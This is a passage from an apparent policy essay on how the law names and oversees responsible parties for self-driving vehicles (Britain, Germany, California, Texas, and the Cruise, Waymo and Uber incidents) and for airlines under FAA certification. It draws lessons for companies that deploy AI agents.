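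The Department for Transport expects the operator to monitor its vehicles and their journeys. The operator might track each vehicle's location, destination and number of people on board, and it might send help or advise the driving system from a remote centre. The Law Commissions intended the operator's staff to respond to alerts when a vehicle breaks down, has a collision or meets a problem it cannot handle, rather than to watch the road.

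The operator is the closest British equivalent to the deployer of an AI agent, but a deployer would need to do more than answer alerts. A car's sensors can detect a collision, but a refund agent that misreads the returns policy usually has nothing comparable to detect the mistake. It therefore raises no alert, and the retailer will find the error only by checking some of the agent's ordinary decisions.

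The department has also asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support at a time. A regulator of AI agents would face the same question about reviewers. A low limit would remove much of the saving from automation, while a high one would leave the reviewer with too little time to think.

One company can be both the entity and the operator. If they are separate, the entity can face sanctions when its vehicle commits a traffic infraction, unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules wholly caused the infraction. The entity can still be sanctioned if its software contributed even slightly. An operator may hire others for maintenance, data management or even remote operations, but it keeps the ultimate responsibility, so it cannot reduce its liability by using contractors as an employer often can.

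### Candour, sanctions and no-blame investigation

The government depends heavily on what companies report about their own vehicles. Under the Act, regulations can require entities and operators to collect and share information, and the Secretary of State can demand documents and interviews. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading safety information or fails to provide required safety information, but it has a defence if it can prove due diligence. The maximum prison sentence for an individual is five years, or 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of dangerous incident that the missing information would have warned about.

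These offences address Arlen and Kraakman's problem that a company may prefer not to report its own wrongs. Reporting a traffic infraction would not bring an automatic penalty. The Law Commissions explained that an entity would not receive the £130 fine that a human driver gets for stopping in a box junction. The regulator would discuss with the entity how and why the infraction happened, and then choose a sanction. But hiding a dangerous fault could send a manager to prison.

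But a company cannot withhold information that it never collected. Whether the offences also discourage a company from choosing not to collect information depends on what it must record, which the Act leaves to regulations. Similarly, a duty to be honest about an AI agent's logs would achieve little if the deployer could choose not to keep any.

After launch, an "in-use" regulator would check that vehicles remain safe and legal. When the Law Commissions asked whether Britain needed such a scheme, 56 of the 63 respondents agreed and none disagreed. The insurer AXA said a vehicle might comply with driving rules at first but "quickly become out of step with regulation" in later years. The Secretary of State would also have to monitor the performance of all authorised vehicles and publish a report every year.

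The regulator would begin with advice and warnings. If these failed, it could issue a compliance notice, which orders the company to take specific corrective steps, or a fine, which can grow daily while a breach continues. It could also suspend or withdraw the authorisation, or vary it, for example by removing some roads from it. The Act allows a suspension while the regulator is still investigating a suspected breach.

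A redress notice requires the company to put right or compensate for harm to road users, even if the harm is only "inconvenience or annoyance". It could cover cases too small for a lawsuit, such as a driverless taxi that blocks a street for twenty minutes. The same power would suit the refund agent, because a regulator could order the retailer to find and repay every customer whose valid £20 claim the agent had refused, including those who never complained.

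The government has not yet set the maximum fine. The maximums that the Department for Transport cites from other laws range from a fixed £2 million for users of radio equipment to 10% of turnover for gas companies. A fixed limit of £2 million would do little to deter a large technology company, so a percentage of turnover seems better.

Separate inspectors would investigate incidents to find the cause without assigning blame, as Britain's accident investigators already do for air, rail and sea accidents. They could make recommendations but not fine anyone. Companies may speak more openly to such an inspector than to a regulator that can suspend their vehicles. For AI agents, an inspector would be most useful when the same model causes similar mistakes at many retailers, because each retailer might see only one or two.

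### Who pays after a crash

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer, rather than the authorised entity, compensates the victim first. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The person who would otherwise have been driving may also be able to claim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from another liable party, such as a second driver or the producer of a defective vehicle.

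Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who is owed £90,000 in damages for her injuries. The car's insurer pays her this sum whether or not it can prove that the car was defective. If it can, it may recover the money from the producer. Otherwise, it bears the loss and may raise its premiums. Recovery may be hardest when the defect is in software sent to the car after its sale, because product liability law may not cover such software.

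Insurers need data to resolve these claims, especially to show whether the car was driving itself. The Law Commissions recommended that vehicles record the time and place whenever the driving system starts, stops or detects a collision. They wanted companies to keep these records for 39 months, which covers the usual three-year limit for an injured person to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The government is considering making this compulsory. By comparison, the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short for a customer who discovers the harm late.

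The British scheme makes one company responsible for how the vehicle drives, but an insurer pays the victim first and can then seek to recover the money from that company. Victims therefore do not depend on the company's solvency, and the regulator can act before anyone sues. However, if insurers rarely recover their money, the company's incentive to monitor closely comes mainly from sanctions and its reputation, and it would have little incentive if the regulator seldom used its powers. A register of AI deployers would not give victims an insurer to claim from, because the law does not generally require companies to insure their agents. Unless the law added compulsory insurance, customers would have to pursue the deployer themselves.

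### What is in force in Britain

The 2018 insurance rules are in force, but most of the 2024 Act still needs regulations before it can take effect. The government expects to complete these in the second half of 2027. It decided to bring forward permits for pilot passenger services, such as driverless taxis. These permits can limit a service to certain areas and vehicles.

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, set out ten draft principles for public consultation. Vehicles should, for example, respond to hazards proactively, interact safely with the people most at risk in a collision, and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The regulated company would be responsible for making sure the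 vehicles comply with the principles. The department planned a separate consultation on the authorisation process.

The draft holds automated vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of average drivers, who include people who are drunk or distracted. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because early deployments would be too small to yield statistically significant results. A numerical standard would be more practical for a refund agent, which may make enough decisions in a week for a good estimate of its error rate if somebody checks a random sample.

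The department also refers to a draft United Nations regulation, which was expected to take effect in early 2027. It would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to monitor and report on their driving systems in service. The draft is more explicit about monitoring than the British Act, which requires the entity to keep the vehicle up to standard but leaves most of the detail to later rules.

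### Germany, California and Texas

Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, divides the duties among three parties. The manufacturer must assess the risks and protect the vehicle against hacking. The "holder", the person or company that keeps the vehicle for its own use, must maintain it and arrange for its supervision. The technical supervisor is a human who can switch the vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle suggests when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor need not watch constantly but must react when the vehicle signals a problem. The Law Commissions note that federal and local authorities both have powers over the area in which the vehicle may operate.

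Under German law, a victim can generally claim from the vehicle's holder without proving fault. A bus company that runs driverless shuttles is the holder, so German law comes closer than British law to making the deployer responsible. The manufacturer keeps duties of its own because the holder cannot repair the manufacturer's software. Requiring a human supervisor ensures that somebody has the power to intervene, which would be valuable for AI agents too. However, the supervisor could become an easy person to blame for a fault that he or she had no way of seeing.

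Police officers in California used to have no clear way to ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, under a law called AB 1777, they can send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when its car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department grants the permits for driverless cars and can suspend them, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. The notices give the department information that does not depend on the company's own monitoring.

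AB 1777 also requires companies that run cars with nobody aboard to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. If emergency officials ask them to keep an area clear, they have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. An outsider can time the response, which makes this duty easier to enforce than a general duty to oversee a journey. A comparable rule for the refund agent might give the retailer five minutes after a warning from the bank to cut off the agent's access to the payment system.

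Texas has less demanding rules under SB 2807, passed in 2025. A company needs state authorisation to run vehicles commercially without a human driver. To get it, the company mainly has to declare that its vehicles meet certain conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition if the driving system fails. The state can suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. This process costs little to administer and identifies a responsible company, but the state learns little from the declaration about how closely the company watches its vehicles.

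| Law | Named party | Responsible for | Required monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 Act (mostly not yet in force) | Authorised self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives | Must ensure that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test, with details left to regulations |
| Britain, 2024 Act (mostly not yet in force) | Licensed operator | Journeys with no responsible person aboard | Must detect and respond to problems |
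| Britain, 2018 Act | Insurer | Paying victims first | None |
| Germany | Holder | Maintenance, supervision and paying victims | Must arrange technical supervision and store data |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Switching the vehicle off and approving manoeuvres | Must respond to the vehicle's signals |
| Germany | Manufacturer | Risk assessment and security | Must keep the vehicle secure against hacking while in use |
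| California | Manufacturer | Traffic violations and emergency response | Must pass on police notices, provide an emergency line and redirect cars within two minutes |
| Texas | Authorised company | Commercial driverless vehicles | Must have vehicles that record data, with no detailed duty to review it |

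## Did those laws lead companies to watch their vehicles more closely?

Britain has not yet authorised any vehicle under the 2024 Act, so the evidence comes mainly from the United States, where companies have carried passengers in driverless cars for several years. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, investigates defects and oversees recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes.

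Nobody measured how closely these companies watched their cars both before and after the rules took effect. Incident records are the next best evidence, because they give some idea of what a company saw, how quickly it acted and whom it told.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

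Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, shows that the company had plenty of information within hours. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. Video from the car's nine cameras was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the data had uploaded. More than 200 employees joined an online "war room", and over 100 of them, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials that day.

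The leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. At 1:22 a.m. the head of government affairs suggested opening the meetings with a four-second clip to "establish clear fault of human driver". Staff instead played, or tried to play, the full video. They did not mention the dragging because they assumed officials would see it and ask. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

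Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written account of the crash, including what happened after the impact. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), the account left out the dragging. NHTSA received the full video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the account then or in a second report ten days after the crash. The DMV complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

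Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. But its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent.

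Cruise had cameras, people at the scene and an emergency procedure, and within a night it knew what its car had done, but it then failed to tell the regulators. Arlen and Kraakman worried about a different problem, that a liable company would avoid looking for its own wrongs. Cruise's conduct that night would have largely satisfied a law that only required a deployer to keep logs and read them. Britain's offences for withholding safety information are aimed at failures to disclose like Cruise's.

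### Fines, damages or the permit?

The fines were small compared with Cruise's losses. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million penalty over the alleged cover-up and had offered $75,000. California's Public Utilities Commission eventually settled for $112,500. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September, according to the news report *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash*, and federal prosecutors added $500,000. The three fines total about $2.1 million, or about 0.08% of the $2.7 billion GM lost on Cruise in 2023.

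Cruise also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to press reports. That is several times the fines, but GM could easily afford it.

Losing the permit did far more damage. Cruise could no longer run driverless cars in its home city, and within two days it stopped running them everywhere else. It recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

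The permit suspension was therefore probably the sanction that mattered most, although it did not close Cruise by itself. GM said it closed Cruise because of the cost of expansion and growing competition, and a profitable company might have survived the same suspension. The agreement with prosecutors required Cruise to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. Those reports might have shown whether punishment improves monitoring, but GM gave up on robotaxis less than a month after the agreement became public.

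### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a longer record. Its recalls seldom involve a garage because Waymo owns the cars and updates their software itself, often before it files the recall. Each filing includes Waymo's own chronology of the fault. Since Waymo has an interest in looking alert, these chronologies are better evidence of when events happened than of why the company acted.

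Waymo made two early corrections quickly. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records that the company discussed both collisions with NHTSA four days later and had updated every car within 32 days. In May 2024, a Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole in an alley, and an internal committee took up the case the next day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the software had given the pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard edge to the road beside it. Waymo corrected both problems across the fleet in 16 days.

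Collisions with gates and chains went on much longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and its opening notice cited reports that companies had filed under the federal crash reporting order. Ten days later it asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains, the first in December 2022. Waymo replied in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem through its own safety process and that updates were under way. Even so, the corrected software did not reach the last car until December 2024, by which time Waymo had told NHTSA of nine more such collisions. Nobody was hurt in any of them. Crash reporting worked well in this case because it let a regulator see a pattern in accidents too minor for anyone to sue over.

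### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In mid-September 2025 Waymo widely released software that used a new method to predict what other road users will do. Some of its cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on too early, because the software treated them as blocking the bus. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September.

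Waymo had quickly detected a fault that an update introduced, and updates are also a likely source of faults in AI agents. But other people were finding the fault too. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* mentions a video that an Atlanta television station broadcast in September, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) confirms that the agency began its investigation because of a media report. In Austin, where school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, the school district documented 19 violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, then asked the company whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it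 would file a recall.

Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and the new software reached every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's chronology doesn't give the exact day the engineers traced the fault, so the investigation may have prompted their discovery or come too late to affect it.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still loading, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. Five other vehicles passed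 the same bus. Human review made the Waymo car's decision worse, and a retailer that sends its agent's doubtful refunds to a hurried clerk runs a similar risk.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo's own monitoring was good enough to find the fault, but outsiders had to keep counting violations to judge whether the fault was gone. They could do so only because the buses had cameras.

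### Floods and closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's first response to a fault was often to keep its cars away from the place where it occurred. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, and slowed down instead of stopping. That same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company stopped its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall, and the agency told it to file an amended report describing the fix.

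Keeping cars out of roadworks was harder. In April, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars entered roadworks around San Francisco. An internal committee restricted freeway driving both times, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips nine days later.

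Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents followed corrective actions taken in response to those in May. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then halted freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California.

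Waymo had restricted its cars in the spring without waiting for an order, but in the autumn they were still using freeways after eight incidents in about five weeks, and a regulator with power over the permit took them off those roads. A company can use monitoring to learn how often something goes wrong, but it still has to decide how often is too often, and it may set a different limit than the public would.

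| Fault | Earliest event cited | Who raised it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | December 2023 | Waymo | All cars updated in 32 days |
| Utility pole | May 2024 | Waymo | All cars updated in 16 days |
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | Waymo, by its own account, and NHTSA from crash reports | All cars updated after two years |
| School buses | September 2025 | Waymo, a television station and a school district | All cars updated in 56 days, but violations continued |
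| Freeway roadworks | April 2026 | Waymo | All cars updated in 79 days, but similar incidents followed |
| Flooded roads | April 2026 | Waymo | Operating limits the same day, with the permanent correction still to come |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Waymo and the DMV | Freeway driving halted, with the permanent correction still to come |

Waymo's corrections took between a day and two years, although much the same federal rules applied throughout. The type of fault seems to explain more of this difference than the law does. Waymo can close a road to its cars in hours and correct a map in days, but teaching the software to recognise every kind of roadworks is much harder. The recalls also do not show that Waymo became more careless, because its fleet grew about tenfold, from 444 cars in the first recall to 4,488 in the latest.

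Federal crash reporting helped only when there was a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* shows that it covered the crash into the pole because a truck had to tow the damaged car away. It did not cover cars that passed a school bus or drove between traffic cones without hitting anything, and these were the faults that recurred. The notices that Californian police have been able to send since July 2026 could help, since an officer can report a violation that harmed nobody, but it is too early to know whether they make companies more watchful. A similar reporting rule for AI agents would need to include near misses, such as a leak of bank details that staff caught before anyone used them.

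### Waymo's safety figures

Rivers cites Waymo's most recent figure, that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives older company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo's published comparisons measure its crashes per mile against those of human drivers in the cities where it operates.

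The average driver is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles. The company also makes the comparison itself, and human crash rates are partly estimated because people do not report every minor collision to the police. Differences this large would probably remain even after large corrections.

The crash figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers, but weak evidence about monitoring. The cars might crash less because staff find and correct faults quickly, or because the software was good to begin with. The school bus violations would not have changed the crash figures.

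### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as the safety driver, responsible for watching the road and taking over if necessary. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB's 2019 investigation found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Uber could check recordings of its safety drivers but rarely did.

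The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's inattention and that Uber's poor oversight contributed to it. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human in a system like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having little control over how it behaved. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island accident, after which much of the blame fell on the plant's operators.

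Vasquez is an imperfect example, since she could have braked and was not supposed to be watching television. But Uber had given her a long, dull task that people are known to do badly, and then hardly checked how she did it. Her prosecution gave Uber no direct reason to check more. A retailer could likewise blame its AI agent's bad refunds on the clerk who nominally approved them. If the law named the retailer, it could still dismiss the clerk, but the retailer itself would have to answer to customers and the regulator.

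After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began to track drivers' attention in real time. By then Arizona had suspended Uber's permission to test, Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family, and the death had made news around the world. A company can evidently have strong reasons to monitor without facing a criminal charge, though these led Uber to improve its monitoring only after Herzberg had died.

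### How much credit does naming deserve?

Naming one company as legally responsible probably explains only a modest part of Waymo's monitoring. Waymo was also under pressure from permits, crash reports, recalls, lawsuits and the fear of losing passengers, and no similar company operated without these pressures to compare it with. Waymo stopped freeway rides even in states that had not ordered it to, which suggests that the California permit was not the only pressure, although Waymo may have expected other regulators to follow. Cruise filed a false report while operating in the same city under the same state and federal rules, so a company's management must matter a good deal too.

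These cases are also a weak test of the effect of naming, because there was never much doubt about which company to name. Waymo and Cruise each developed the software, ran the cars and branded them. The law did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer, and the company that found a fault could also correct it. Naming was still necessary for the other rules to work, because the DMV needed a permit holder whose permit it could suspend, and NHTSA needed a company to answer its questions.

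A register would add more for AI agents than for robotaxis, because the agents' deployers are harder to identify. But it would achieve less by itself, because a retailer is less likely than a robotaxi company to have an outsider checking its work. Other drivers can see a robotaxi pass a school bus, and cameras can record it. When a refund agent wrongly turns down a customer, the conversation is private, and the customer may well believe the agent.

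## How does airline certification tie permission to fly to continuous monitoring?

Outsiders have been checking airlines' work for much longer than they have been checking robotaxi companies'. In the United States, a company cannot sell seats on scheduled flights until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives it a certificate. The FAA can inspect the company at any time afterwards and can take the certificate away. Other countries do much the same, because Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires international airlines to hold an air operator certificate from their own government.

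An airline resembles the deployer of an AI agent more closely than Waymo does. Airlines usually buy their aircraft from a manufacturer such as Boeing, which designed them and knows far more about how they work. But the airline decides where to fly them, who flies them and when to ground them.

### A list of permitted flights

The certificate contains little more than the airline's name, base and number. The details are in a separate document, the operations specifications. According to *Certification*, in the US government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), this document lists each aircraft by registration, the airports and areas the airline may fly to, and the time limits for inspecting and overhauling equipment. The airline may not use an unlisted aircraft or airport. In effect, the FAA defines an operational design domain for the company, much as a British authorisation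 does for a vehicle.

To change the list, an airline normally applies at least 15 days ahead, or 90 days ahead for a larger change, such as adding a type of aircraft that no airline has yet proved in service. The FAA can also change the list itself. It normally gives the airline at least a week to object and 30 days before the change takes effect, but in an emergency the change takes effect the same day. An airline that has not flown a kind of scheduled operation for 30 days must give five days' notice before resuming it, so that inspectors can re-examine the company. A similar check would make sense for an AI agent that has gone unused while its developer updated the model.

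The FAA can suspend an airline's certificate just for failing to produce a required record. This partly closes the gap in the British vehicle law, where a company cannot withhold information it never collected. An airline with no maintenance records breaks the rules even if its aircraft are sound.

Each airline must also employ five full-time managers: a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector. It must tell the FAA within ten days if one of them leaves. The FAA may accept fewer managers for a simpler operation. It can refuse a certificate to a company that gives control or a key post to someone who materially contributed to another airline losing its certificate. A register of AI deployers could copy this rule with little effort, which would make it harder for the people behind a failed deployer to return under a new company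 name.

### Who is in control?

Operational control means authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the airline responsible for operational control, which it exercises through the pilot and a dispatcher on the ground. The dispatcher monitors each flight's progress and must cancel or reroute it if either the dispatcher or the pilot thinks it cannot continue safely. Both must sign a release before departure, and eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows them to sign only if they both believe the flight is safe, so either can prevent a departure.

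The dispatcher still works for a company that loses money when it cancels a flight. After an Alaska Airlines crash killed 88 people in 2000, accident investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight just to stay on schedule (FAA, *AC 120-101 CHG 1*). A clerk with the power to switch off an AI refund agent on the busiest shopping day of the year would face similar pressure.

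When one airline hires another's aircraft and crew, an arrangement called a wet lease, it can be unclear which airline is in control. The FAA decides this before the flights begin. The airlines send it a copy of the lease, and it looks at who provides and trains the crew, maintains the aircraft, dispatches the flights and sets the schedule. It then records its decision in the operations specifications as needed. When a retailer buys a packaged refund service, a regulator could likewise decide in advance who controls the AI agent, by asking who writes its instructions, sets its spending limit, reads its logs and can stop it. This would take some work, but less than a court would need to decide the same question after an accident.

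Airlines also hire outside companies to maintain their aircraft. Under eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the airline remains primarily responsible for the condition of its aircraft, whoever does the work. It must be "directly in charge" of important contracted work, which means it must be available to make decisions but need not watch every mechanic. It must also have a system for checking whether its maintenance programme works and for correcting it. Each month, it must give the FAA an up-to-date list of its contractors. Where the rules require an inspection, the person who did the work may not inspect it.

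These rules avoid the problem that Arlen and MacLeod found in employers' liability, where a company may reduce its legal risk by controlling its contractors less. An airline that stopped supervising its repair shop would still be responsible for the aircraft and would also break the supervision rule. The comparison is weaker for the inside of an AI model, because a retailer can only observe how the model behaves, while an airline's inspector can open a panel and look at a repair.

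### Safety management systems

An airline could satisfy all these rules and still learn about dangers mainly from accidents. The safety management system is meant to find those dangers earlier. The company looks for hazards, judges how serious and how likely their effects are, introduces a control, and checks whether it works. If it doesn't, the company starts again. In an example from the FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, an airline's pilots find that landings at one airport have become more difficult. One pilot might not report it, but if several do, managers can see a pattern and warn the airport.

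American airlines must follow Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, which sets out what a safety management system must contain. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* lists monitoring of operations, audits, incident investigations, and a confidential channel through which employees can report problems without fear of reprisal. The airline must also assess the risks whenever it introduces a new system or revises an old one. Under a similar rule, a retailer that uses an AI agent would have to assess the risks of each new version of the underlying model. The requirements vary with the size of the company, and a business with a single pilot who does all the work does not need a confidential reporting channel.

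Every company under Part 5 must identify an "accountable executive". This person has final authority over the company's operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. The British nominated individual for self-driving vehicles is responsible only for information. At a retailer, a compliance officer who could ask for more reviewers but not hire them would not qualify as an accountable executive under the American rule.

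In 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require safety management systems at airlines. The FAA issued the rule in 2015, and every airline had an acceptable system by 2018. In 2024 the FAA extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, commercial air tours, and the main manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers. Congress had required the FAA to include manufacturers in a law it passed after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Most of the companies already in business have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

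The 2024 rule also requires a company that finds a hazard to warn any business it works with that could act on it. The FAA gives the example of an air ambulance operator whose helicopter nearly flew into the ground because the volume of its terrain alarm kept changing. The operator rules out worn wiring, learns that a previous owner had the alarm fitted, then traces the alarm's maker and warns it. The operator does not have to warn other helicopter operators, so they depend on the maker to warn them. Under a similar rule, a retailer whose agent obeyed instructions hidden in complaints would have to tell the developer, the only company able to warn all the other retailers.

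### Flight data and protected reports

Modern aircraft record their speed, height, descent and other data throughout every flight. Many airlines analyse these recordings after ordinary flights as well as accidents, a practice called flight operational quality assurance. An airline might compare how steeply its crews descend below 2,000 feet at different airports. If one airport stands out, the airline can change its training or procedures and check later recordings to see whether the change helped.

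The same recordings can prove that a crew broke a rule. According to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), airlines and pilots' associations supported the analysis but said they would not keep taking part unless a regulation prevented the FAA from using the data to punish them. This is a real example of the discouraged monitoring that Arlen and Kraakman describe. However, the airlines had an interest in making the threat, and nobody tested whether they would have carried it out.

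In its 2001 rule, the FAA offered not to use data from an airline's approved monitoring programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan, give the FAA summary data, and report each correction it makes. If the data show that a correction is necessary and the airline doesn't make it, the FAA can withdraw its approval of the programme, and data collected after that are no longer protected from use in enforcement.

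Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Flight recordings show what an aircraft did, but a pilot can explain that two switches look alike in the dark. Similarly, an AI agent's logs might show that it used last year's returns policy, while an employee could explain that nobody knew whose job it was to upload the new one.

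Besides fear of punishment by the regulator, the difficulties include public disclosure and the use of flight data in civil lawsuits, according to AVweb's *FOQA*. A federal statute, as published by GovInfo, limits what the FAA may disclose from voluntary safety reports and flight data, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) adds protection for approved flight-data programmes. But the statute does not protect hazard warnings that the 2024 rule requires a company to send to the FAA. If a warning goes to another business, the FAA cannot stop that business from passing it on. The Cargo Airline Association warned that the new duty could discourage voluntary reports. American judges have disagreed about whether crash victims may see employees' safety reports.

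For AI agents, protection from fines is easier to justify than protection from customers' claims. A retailer that discovers its agent wrongly refused 200 refunds could avoid a fine by correcting the agent and repaying all the customers. Hiding the records from those customers would leave them to bear the loss. The exception for deliberate acts would also matter, because a retailer could instruct its agent to refuse doubtful claims and later call the refusals a mistake.

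### Twin-engine flights across oceans

A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but the crew then needs to land fairly soon. From 1953, an American rule kept aircraft with two or three engines within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at the speed they could sustain after losing an engine. Three-engine aircraft became exempt in 1964. The rule forced twins to take long detours over oceans, even as jet engines became much more reliable.

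FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes how the limit on flying time from an airport grew under ETOPS, which originally stood for extended twin-engine operations. The FAA began to approve flights up to 120 minutes from an airport in June 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific. Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) announced the rule that allowed longer distances.

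The FAA first approves the combination of aircraft and engine, and then the airline that wants to fly it. An airline cannot make up for an unproven engine on these routes by operating carefully, or for careless operation by citing the engine's good record elsewhere. For one of the smallest steps, to 75 minutes, the aircraft needs no special design approval, but FAA rules still require enough favourable experience to show that it is reliable. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline was normally expected to fly 120-minute routes with the same aircraft and engine for about a year before moving to 180. Even the small step from 120 to 138 minutes requires extra training for maintenance staff, dispatchers and crews, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile.

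The permission comes with closer monitoring. Under the eCFR maintenance rules, the airline must check the aircraft immediately before each extended flight and track the engines' condition and oil use. It must report any unplanned engine shutdown within 96 hours and investigate the cause. It also calculates its shutdown rate over the past twelve months. If the rate exceeds a limit, the airline must review its whole operation for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days.

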